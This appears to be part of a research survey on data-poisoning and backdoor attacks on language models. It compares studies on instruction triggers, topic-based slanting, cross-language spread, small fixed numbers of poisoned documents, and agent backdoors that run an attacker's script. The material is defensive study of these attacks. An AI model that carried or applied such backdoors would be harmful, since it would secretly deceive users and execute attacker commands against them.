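Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the smallest FLAN-T5 model (80 million weights) on one set of film reviews, SST2. They added a neutral phrase to 181 of the positive reviews and left the labels correct. They tested the phrase on negative reviews from SST2 and three other collections. In one version, the phrase always came at the end of the review in both training and testing, and in another its position was random.

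| Negative test reviews | No poisoning | Phrase at the end | Phrase at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (films, poisoned in training) | 9.9% | 99.2% | 63.8% |
| IMDB (films) | 6.7% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.0% | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Amazon (products) | 3.7% | 77.5% | 16.2% |

The end-of-text results confirm that clean-label poison can spread between collections, even in a model about a tenth the size of the smallest that Wan and colleagues tested. But the task was always the same, and every test used the same question about whether the review was positive. The random-position version spread very little. The end-of-text backdoor also lost most of its effect on the other collections when the testers moved the phrase to the start. Its success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 85.0% to 23.1%.

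These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wan and colleagues, whose trigger replaced names wherever they appeared and still affected thirteen tasks. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the weak results arose because a stray phrase fits poorly in mid-sentence. A name fits naturally into many positions. The difference may also come from the much smaller model, or from training on one dataset instead of ten. No experiment has separated these causes.

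In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the spread of a backdoor's effects to other tasks as a problem for the attacker. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a backdoored model, and an unsuspecting user adapts it to an unrelated task. If the trigger produces strange results there too, the user may notice. They planted a backdoor in four models, including T5 and BART, by poisoning 1% of a film-review dataset. To simulate the user, they kept the backdoored weights fixed and trained only a small added classifier on each new task. The models therefore chose from a list of labels instead of writing text, so the results are weaker evidence about instruction-tuned models.

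The trigger still distorted the results. In the most extreme case, BERT, an older classification model, sorted descriptions into 14 categories and put 99.88% of the triggered ones under "Animal". The researchers measured this distortion with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model gives each label as often with the trigger as without it. The "Animal" case scored 2.79. For T5, the scores on ten new tasks depended heavily on the backdoor's original target. They ranged from 0.003 to 0.33 when the target had been "positive", and from 0.16 to 2.5 when it had been "negative", with the highest score on sorting medical texts. Unlike in the verdict experiment, the new tasks often had no favourable or unfavourable answer, so the backdoor's effect spread to them, but which labels it favoured was arbitrary.

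Zhang and colleagues also suppressed the spread by training the backdoored model on four additional tasks in which the trigger appeared with correct labels. T5's divergence on the medical texts fell from 2.5 to 0.06, while the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time on the film reviews. This supports the idea that a trigger affects other tasks partly because nothing in their training data contradicts it.

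### Poison without a trigger phrase, and poison in one language

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on decoder-only models in which the task itself activates the planted behaviour, without a special word. The attacker adds 10 poisoned examples of a creative-writing task to 1,000 clean examples of other tasks, to make the model mention, say, a particular country whenever it writes a poem. Across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on the targeted task and in only 0.47% of outputs on 50 other tasks.

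This containment is roughly what we would expect from the task-diversity results, since all the poison was in one task. Even in the worst configuration, the rate on the other tasks was at most 6.6%. However, these rates are averages over 50 varied tasks, so the rate could still be high on one or two tasks similar to the poisoned one.

Backdoors can also transfer between languages. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned a fifth of the Portuguese and Vietnamese examples in a 12-language training set for BLOOM, a multilingual decoder-only model. They tested each language with a translation of the trigger sentence. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average and more than 98% of the time in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, though none of those five had poisoned examples. With GPT-4o, success averaged 99% across 26 languages.

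A later attempt to reproduce this found no spread. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simplified version of the experiment on three other models, with two poisoned languages and two ways of writing the poison, in which the success rate in unpoisoned languages was 0% in all 24 combinations. The survey tentatively attributes the difference to how well each model handles several languages, since He and colleagues had found that the attack spread further in larger versions of BLOOM. If that is right, a model's ability to apply what it learns in one language to another also determines how far the attack spreads. The simplified set-up may also have contributed to the null result.

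## Experiments in which the instruction itself is the trigger

Wan and colleagues put their trigger in the text that the model had to process, without changing the instructions. In the same year, Xu and colleagues used the instruction itself as the trigger. They replaced the instruction in about 1% of the training examples but kept every input and correct answer, which makes theirs a clean-label attack.

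The swap can still teach the model a false rule. If all the training reviews that carry the new instruction really are positive, the model can learn to answer "positive" whenever that instruction appears, even if the review is negative.

### Instruction triggers compared with input triggers

The main experiments used FLAN-T5 and four classification datasets: film reviews (positive or negative), forum posts (hateful or not), tweets (four emotions) and questions (six types, such as questions about a person or an abbreviation). These datasets are small, so poisoning 1% of one meant poisoning between 32 and 77 examples. Each dataset had one target answer, such as "anger" for the tweets. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on the instructions in the FLAN collection, so the researchers took their clean instructions from PromptSource to simulate training on newly contributed material. They ran each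 experiment three times, each with a different random selection of poisoned examples.

"Instructions as Backdoors" compares five attacks that change the input with twelve that change the instruction. In the strongest attack, ChatGPT wrote a fluent replacement instruction for each dataset, relevant to the task but worded differently from the original. This attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for the best input attack, BITE, which plants words that correlate with the target answer.

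| Dataset | Strongest instruction attack | BITE | Best input attack for that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Forum posts | 94.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Tweets | 88.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Questions | 99.1% | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| Average | 95.4% | 46.0% | 57.3% |

BITE's average is pulled down by its failure on the question dataset, where another input attack did much better. An attacker who picked the best input attack for each dataset would average about 57%, still far below the instruction attack's average. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the unpoisoned model's on all four datasets.

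Xu and colleagues give no success rate for an unpoisoned model, so the comparison lacks a baseline. This matters most for the forum posts, where three weak triggers of different kinds all scored between 35% and 36%. That looks more like the model's ordinary error rate than an effect of the triggers. If so, the strongest attack added about 60 points to the success rate on that dataset, not 94.

### Why the instruction might carry more weight

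Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to the instruction than to the input. This is plausible because the same film review could come with a request to classify, translate or summarize it, and only the instruction determines which task the model should do. Training on many tasks therefore rewards a model for changing its whole output when the instruction changes. But the researchers recorded only the models' answers and did not measure how much weight the models gave to each part of the text.

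Some of their results bear on the conjecture, because they tried similar triggers in different places. These are the average success rates over the four datasets:

| Kind of trigger | In the input | Added to the instruction | Replacing the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 17.1% | 22.8% | not tested |
| A fixed, irrelevant sentence | 21.2% | 35.6% | 65.6% |
| Biblical style | 17.3% | not tested | 88.1% |
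| Unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | not tested | 85.8% |

Every trigger worked better in the instruction than in the input, as the conjecture predicts. But the rare words gained less than six points, and replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym succeeded only 12.4% of the time, less than any of the input attacks. The attacks that added a phrase to the instruction reached 35.6% and 42.5%, so on average they did not consistently beat the input attacks, although Xu and colleagues write that all three of their groups of instruction attacks did.

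Repetition could explain part of the gap. A replacement instruction is the same string in every poisoned example, whereas a review rewritten in biblical style is different each time, so the model has to learn to recognise the style. The fixed sentence gives the fairest comparison because its wording never varies, and its success rate still tripled when it replaced the instruction. But replacing the instruction also removes the words that state the task, which leaves less text to counteract the trigger. Even an instruction unrelated to any of the tasks had an average success rate of 80.4%, though its rate on the tweets was only 27.6%.

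### Other tasks, fragments and empty answers

To test whether an attacker can reuse one instruction across tasks, Xu and colleagues poisoned the other three datasets with the instruction written for film reviews. On all three, it did better than the best input attack and about as well as the instruction attacks made for that dataset. A model could learn, for example, to answer "abbreviation" whenever a question came with an instruction about film reviews. Reusing an instruction saves the attacker work, but a reviewer would easily spot a film-review instruction in a set of general-knowledge questions.

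Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model poisoned on one dataset would misbehave on tasks it had never trained on. They took the most strongly affected model for each of the four datasets and ran it on 15 other datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, word meanings, pronoun reference, logical inference between sentences and several kinds of sentence understanding. An output counted as a success if it was the original target answer, whatever the new task asked for. For example, if the model had learned to answer "yes" about film reviews, a "yes" also counted when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They report high success rates with no further poisoning.

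The backdoor spreads to other tasks more crudely here than in Wan and colleagues' verdict experiment, where the model gave the favourable answer in each new task's own terms. Here the model repeats one fixed answer, which may not be among the options, so a user would often notice. The poisoned model should also be compared with an unpoisoned one given the same instruction, since any model might occasionally answer "yes" to an instruction about film reviews.

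Xu and colleagues overstate their case when they say that triggers in the input cannot transfer in these ways. The phrase that Wan and colleagues inserted into inputs affected thirteen held-out tasks, and anyone can add a fixed phrase to any text. The claim is more reasonable for attacks such as BITE, which need new work for each dataset.

In another experiment, the researchers cut off the end of the poisoned instruction before giving it to the model, and the attack still had a high success rate when only the first tenth remained. If this holds generally, a developer who blocks the exact wording of a known trigger will miss fragments that also work. However, the instructions in this experiment were encoded or compressed versions, mostly strings of random-looking characters. Xu and colleagues point out that a model learns such strings easily because nothing else in the training data resembles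 them. The result may not carry over to natural wording, because the first tenth of an ordinary sentence may be only a word or two that many clean instructions share.

Poisoned instructions can also trigger outputs other than labels. Xu and colleagues trained models to return an empty answer when given the poisoned instruction, and report high success rates for FLAN-T5 and for the decoder-only LLaMA2 and GPT-2. Unlike their main attack, this one uses dirty-label examples. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 to produce one of two hostile sentences, which it did 92.8% and 95.8% of the time. With meaningless strings as the targets, the rates were 95.4% and 93.8%, counting any output that matched the first ten characters. But in the all-task experiment by Wan and colleagues, T5 rarely repeated the phrase from its poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues trained on far more uniform data,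 which may be why their models learned the exact output.

The original classification attack also worked on decoder-only models. The largest LLaMA2, with 70 billion parameters, gave the target answer 96.5% of the time on film reviews, 83.3% on forum posts and 84.4% on tweets. Further training on another dataset mostly left the backdoor in place, but human-feedback training and correct worked examples weakened it. Of the defences tested, only an unlearning method had much effect, and it also reduced accuracy.

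An attacker still needs a way to get the poisoned instruction to the model. Xu and colleagues give the example of a hate-speech detector that an attacker instructs to let hateful posts through. But someone posting on a forum controls only the input, and the forum's developers normally write the instruction. The attack would work if the developers copied the poisoned instruction from a public collection, or if the product let users write their own instructions, as chatbots do.

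### From the wording of a request to its topic

In a later attack called virtual prompt injection, the trigger is the subject of the user's request rather than a set wording. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions about a chosen topic as if the user had added a hidden request, for example to be critical. The hidden request never appears in the user's question or in the training data, where the poisoned examples are ordinary questions about the topic with slanted answers. The researchers note that this is strictly a targeted poisoning attack and only loosely a backdoor, because the topic is part of the question's meaning rather than something added to it.

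They tested the attack on Alpaca, a decoder-only model trained on 52,000 instruction examples, and replaced 520 of these (1%) with poisoned ones. ChatGPT then rated the model's answers to 200 new questions on each topic as positive, neutral or negative.

| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% |

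With only 52 poisoned examples, 40% of the model's answers about Biden were negative. The attack had little effect on related topics or on the quality of answers to general questions. On questions about Biden, however, the average quality rating GPT-4 gave the answers fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. In a separate test, poisoned examples taught the model to add a harmless line of code to Python programs. It did so in 39.6% of Python tasks and 3.0% of Java tasks.

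*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes AutoPoison, an attack with no trigger. Another language model writes fluent poisoned answers to ordinary requests, such as answers that mention a fast-food brand or refuse the request with a plausible reason. The experiments used decoder-only OPT and Llama models and poisoned 1% to 10% of the training examples. The researchers counted brand mentions and refusals with reasons, and found both behaviours on questions unlike those in the training data. A fictional brand worked better than a famous one, perhaps because the model had no earlier associations with it.

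### The same trigger in another language

TUBA, the attack by He and colleagues that spread between languages, usually places its trigger sentence at the end of an open-ended instruction. The tests translate that sentence, so the model has to respond to its meaning and not just its wording.

BLOOM's average of 71.3% includes the two poisoned languages, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The other ten averaged 65.5%, but results varied widely. Six were at 86% or more, while Japanese was at 50.2%, Korean at 20.2%, Thai at 1.3% and German at 0%. He et al. attribute the weak results in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai to BLOOM not having been pretrained on these languages. That explanation doesn't fit Russian, where this attack succeeded every time.

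The results also depended on what the model had to produce. When the Spanish and Indonesian data were poisoned instead, the average success rate was 61.6% for a fixed hostile sentence in English, 74.7% for a refusal in English, and about 57% for a refusal in the user's own language. For German, the rates were 0% for the hostile sentence and 60.2% for the English refusal. All these rates are from a single model, with the same amount of poison and the same trigger.

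For GPT-4o, He and colleagues poisoned a fifth of a fine-tuning set that was entirely in French or entirely in Chinese. Refusal rates across twelve languages averaged 99.5% with the French set and 99.7% with the Chinese set. But the poisoned share was much larger than for BLOOM, where a fifth of the examples in two languages was only about 3% of the whole training set. The backdoor also worked in nearly every test when the trigger was a politician's name or the topic of sport.

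An earlier version of the study, *Transferring Troubles* (2024), reports that the attack was effective on models including mT5, a multilingual version of T5. The version published in 2025 covers seven models, all decoder-only, so it provides no figures for text-to-text models.

### Bias planted by the model's own developer

Das and colleagues used Llama 2 chat models to compare topic triggers with triggers made of particular words. They took their topics and test questions from the study by Yan and colleagues. Their attacker is the model's own developer, who has no data reviewer to deceive, so they could poison anywhere from 5% to 100% of the training data.

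Topic triggers generally made answers more negative than word triggers did. Virtual prompt injection raised the average negativity score from 0.13 to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the training answers also included an ordinary response. The two word-based attacks reached 0.17 to 0.22. Das and colleagues suggest that a topic trigger changes the model more broadly, while a word trigger mostly affects the weights associated with that word.

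Another possible explanation is the quality of the training answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers for virtual prompt injection, but the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. When Das and colleagues trained the model on its own slanted answers by ordinary fine-tuning, with a topic as the trigger, the average score was 0.21, about the same as for the word triggers. Another training method scored higher with Llama 2's answers, at 0.26 to 0.29, so the difference probably doesn't depend only on which model wrote the answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

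### Ten examples for one kind of task

In PoisonForge, by Sun and colleagues, the trigger is a type of task, such as writing a poem. The benchmark draws its tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the dataset used to train Tk-Instruct, but all twelve models tested are decoder-only, unlike Tk-Instruct.

With ten poisoned examples of the targeted task, the average success rate was 38.8% for poems, compared with 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks. Versions of the attack differed even more. The success rate was 26.0% when each poisoned poem mentioned the chosen term once and 57.7% when each mentioned it five times. Longer outputs were harder to poison. When the term appeared once per example, the success rate fell from 33.7% for texts of about 100 words to 11.4% for texts of about 1,000.

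Some models also learned a category from very few examples. In one version, the poisoned poems mentioned seven different years from a list of 56. The trained models used an average of 39 years from the list, and 82% of the years they used had not appeared in the poisoned poems. With celebrities' names, however, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the poisoned poems.

Leakage to other tasks averaged below 0.5%, though three of the twelve models exceeded that, the highest at 1.38%. Even these rates are low enough that ordinary tests of the untargeted tasks would probably miss them. But a developer who read a few dozen of the model's poems could well notice that the same country kept appearing.

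### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

All the studies report how often, or how strongly, an attack changed a model's output. They differ in almost everything else:

| Study | Models | What activates the behaviour | Poisoned share of training data | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | FLAN-T5 (text-to-text); LLaMA2 and GPT-2 (decoder-only) | A particular instruction | Mostly 1% | Share of answers that match the target |
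| Yan and colleagues | Alpaca (decoder-only) | The topic of the request | 0.05% to 2% | Share of answers rated negative or positive |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | OPT and Llama (decoder-only) | Any request | 1% to 10% | Brand mentions and refusals with reasons |
| He and colleagues | BLOOM, GPT-4o and others (decoder-only) | A sentence, name or topic, in any of several languages | Mostly 20% of one or two languages | Share of answers with a set sentence, refusal or brand |
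| Das and colleagues | Llama 2 chat (decoder-only) | A topic or particular words | 5% to 100% | Average negativity from 0 to 1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Twelve decoder-only models | The kind of task | About 1% | Share of outputs that contain a chosen term |

Similar numbers for the same attack can mean different things. Yan and colleagues found that virtual prompt injection made 44.5% of answers about Biden negative. Das and colleagues used the same attack on the same topic and, in one version, got a score of 0.45. Their score is an average degree of negativity rather than a share of answers, so the similar numbers don't establish a close replication. A model that was mildly critical in every answer could score 0.45 on their measure and anything from 0% to 100% on Yan and colleagues' measure, depending on how negative an answer must be for the judge to count it as negative.

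The highest possible score also varies by task. A classifier can give the wrong label for every review, so the maximum is 100%, and 95.4% is close to it. But a question such as which president Biden served under as vice-president is hard to answer negatively. To estimate the highest achievable rate, Yan and colleagues explicitly asked a stronger model to be negative about Biden, and 44.0% of its answers were negative. By that standard, their attack was about as effective as it could be, even though its success rate was less than half that of the strongest instruction attack on FLAN-T5.

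Training methods can matter more than the design of the attack. Sun and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Their attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times as high for LoRA, which could account for some of the difference. Xu and colleagues used LoRA for LLaMA2 to save computing power, so their results for LLaMA2 and FLAN-T5 may not be directly comparable.

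The choice of summary figure can also change how results appear to rank. The best configuration in PoisonForge reached 91.5%, close to the 95.4% of Xu and colleagues. But the 91.5% is the maximum over many combinations of model and attack, while the 95.4% is an average over four datasets for the best of twelve attacks.

The most informative comparisons hold the model, the amount of poison and the judge constant. Yan and colleagues compared their attack with AutoPoison in this way, poisoning 1% of Alpaca's training data with each. Their attack made 44.5% of answers about Biden negative, compared with 10.5% for AutoPoison. On abortion, the figures were 32% and 22%. Poisoned examples about the target topic therefore do more to slant answers on it than the same number spread over random requests. AutoPoison isn't necessarily weaker for its original purpose, which was to change a model's answers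 to requests of every kind.

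## Experiments on model size, number of poisoned examples and dilution with clean data

Most experiments have not found that poisoning becomes harder as language models and their training datasets grow, even though a larger model has learned more from clean text and a fixed number of poisoned examples is a smaller share of a larger dataset. The results for larger T5 models are mixed. In decoder-only models, extra clean data has usually done little to weaken an attack, and in one set of experiments it made the attack much stronger.

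### Model size in T5 and FLAN-T5

Wan and colleagues tested versions of T5 with 770 million to 11 billion weights. In their verdict experiment, 100 dirty-label examples misled the 3-billion-weight model more than twice as often as the 770-million one. The attack's success rate was already close to 100% at 3 billion weights, so it had little room to rise, and it was about the same at 11 billion. With clean-label examples, the success rate was 24.8% at 770 million weights and 55.6% at 3 billion. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the training data to reach a given rate.

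The all-task experiment gave the opposite result. With the trigger inserted, the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0. The unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points. If that loss is similar at every size, the poison itself accounts for about 29 points of the drop in the small model and 17 in the large one.

Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Larger models may be quicker to learn a simple link between a name and a favourable verdict, but also better at following an instruction despite a distracting name. The gap could also be partly chance, given how much the results varied between training runs.

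Xu and colleagues used instruction triggers on five sizes of FLAN-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion weights. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack usually succeeded more often on the two largest models than on the three smaller ones. They suggest that larger models follow instructions more readily, including poisoned ones. Adding poisoned examples generally raised the success rate, but sometimes lowered it slightly.

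The T5 evidence therefore suggests that larger models tend to be easier to poison, with one clear exception. There are also exceptions among decoder-only models, such as the rare-word attack by Qiang and colleagues, which worked slightly less well on the larger Llama 2 model than on the smaller one.

In all these experiments, models of different sizes were trained on the same data. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, which dilutes any poison. Testing the effect of this dilution requires increasing model size and the amount of data together.

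### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied model size, the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean data in pretraining. They trained decoder-only models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

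The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To test whether it worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. They judged an increase of more than 50 to be a visible loss of quality. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

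The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The share of the training data that these make up depends on the model:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

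The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked about equally well. Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, so an attacker who needs only 250 documents has a much easier job.

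The amount of clean data made little difference to the attack, at least within a fourfold range. Runs with half and double the usual data varied the amount of clean text without changing the model, and the attack was again about equally effective. This is evidence against the explanation that larger models learn more from each example and so offset the weakening effect of their extra clean data.

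The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, which the researchers measured before any instruction tuning. It is also not an exact threshold, because they tested no values between 100 and 250.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, an open decoder-only model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. They suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates that include poisoned examples.

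### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a decoder-only chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the backdoor attack needed.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. In the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

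The researchers searched for a simple equation to describe the Llama results and found this one, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For the success rate to stay constant as the dataset grows, 0.86^β × ln(n) must stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln(n) from 6.9 to 11.5, and according to the equation, an attacker could offset that with about 3.4 more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit almost as well, so the precise number means little, but it illustrates how weakly the result depended on dataset size.

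*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar finding for backdoors that make a model issue hidden calls to software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a decoder-only model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, the random seed determined whether a backdoor took hold, and the training loss (the model's error on its training data) didn't predict the outcome. The amount of clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so these runs don't test heavy dilution.

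The number needed was thus more than ten times that for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A "near-constant number" means that the number needed for a given attack changes little as the dataset grows, though it can differ between attacks.

### Model size and repeated attempts

A more complex behaviour also seems to require much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) experimented on agents that carry out a user's request by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request.

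Hu and colleagues pretrained decoder-only models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models as agents on clean data and tested them. Because the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for every model, the comparison isolates the effect of size.

They let each model attempt each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times. Their headline figures count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the malicious command. They also report the share of individual attempts that contained it. The table gives the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

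| Model size (weights) | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

Success rises with model size by either measure. The any-of-32 figure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once among many users. For one user making one request, the risk with the largest model is closer to 51% than to 93%. Results also vary so much between runs that the smallest model's best run beat the middle model's worst run on the any-of-32 measure.

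The two columns also suggest that the backdoor works much better on some requests than on others. If each attempt by the middle model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 97% of requests. The actual figure was 51.9%. Differences between the three runs explain only part of this gap.

Results also depended heavily on the form of the poison. The figures above are for documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact. When the poisoned documents were imitation conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the 4-billion-weight model's any-of-32 rate was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response but don't correct a false belief. With documents that stated the link as fact and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%.

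The finding that 250 documents are enough did not hold in Hu and colleagues' experiments. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs across the three model sizes. Their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, the behaviour was more complex, and the models went through further training before the test. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

Runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, a rare-string trigger and a different dataset size for each model also don't show that a fixed number of such documents has the same effect at every model size. The any-of-32 rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The 20.8% may be mostly luck, because each figure comes from a single run and the middle model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents.

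All three models are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from only these three sizes.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, adding clean data made little difference to the attacks. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can turn harmless-looking poison into a working backdoor.

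Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on the outputs of another copy of itself that has the trait, even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait. They told the decoder-only Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. These lists, with the German instruction removed, were the poisoned examples. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for other users without the German instruction.

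Fresh copies of the model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question came from "Michael", and never if it came from someone else. Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps still produced no German answers, and training on 100,000 poisoned examples without clean ones produced them at most 4.0% of the time.

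Another version of the experiment kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and 0% again when all were. In a repeat with newly generated data, the rate with 30% poisoned was 36.7%, and the peak came at 35% poisoned. The rise and fall therefore seems more reliable than the exact height or position of the peak.

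The effect also appeared in settings that don't depend on subliminal learning:

| Planted behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A small image classifier reads other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

For the 19th-century behaviour, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names and the clean examples were current ones. The 71.9% figure is probably too high, because a language model judged the answers leniently. In a similar experiment on another model, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. The increase in misaligned answers is much smaller than the other effects, and an untrained model already gave such answers 4.3%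 of the time.

### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues propose that clean data helps the model learn which part of the prompt should trigger the planted behaviour. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger ("Michael") always appear together, so the model could link German to either one. If it links German to the task, it answers normally when Michael asks an ordinary question. The clean examples show the same task without German, which makes the name a better predictor of German than the task.

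They express this with ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from several features and penalizes large coefficients. One feature represents the task and another represents the trigger. They assume the task feature is much larger because it covers the whole request and the answer format, while the trigger is only a name. A small coefficient on the task feature can then explain the poisoned examples and incurs little penalty, so the regression favours the task over the trigger.

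On an ordinary question that contains the trigger, the regression predicts that the model will show this fraction of the planted trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). The constants a and c express the penalty as a number of imaginary examples without the trait, a for the task and c for the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration.

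With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 3%. With 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples, the last term falls to 0.015 and L rises to 1/1.315, or 76%. More clean data could raise L only to 77%, because the number of poisoned examples sets the limit. The calculated 3% and 76% are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but this isn't strong evidence for the explanation, because the constants are illustrative.

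The formula correctly predicts that the effect peaks at an intermediate share of poison. For perfectly matched clean data, it predicts a peak when about half of the dataset is poisoned, but in the experiments the peak occurred at around a third. A lower value of q would move the predicted peak toward the observed one, but nobody has measured q.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also fails in one case. Without clean data, it gives an L of about 3% or less, however much poison there is. But Gemma 3 4B, another decoder-only model, learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone, with an average peak rate of 76% for 100,000 examples and 100% for 200,000. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

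### The conditions for the effect

The trigger has to distinguish the poisoned examples from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the names in nine versions of the German experiment, the model never answered in German, even in versions where it had previously done so more than 90% of the time.

The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data lowered the German rate to 0%, and general instruction data did not produce the 19th-century behaviour either. In the misalignment experiment, four general datasets gave rates of 6.0% to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matched data. But unrelated data did not cancel the effect if some matched data remained. Replacing half of the clean number lists lowered the German rate from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers.

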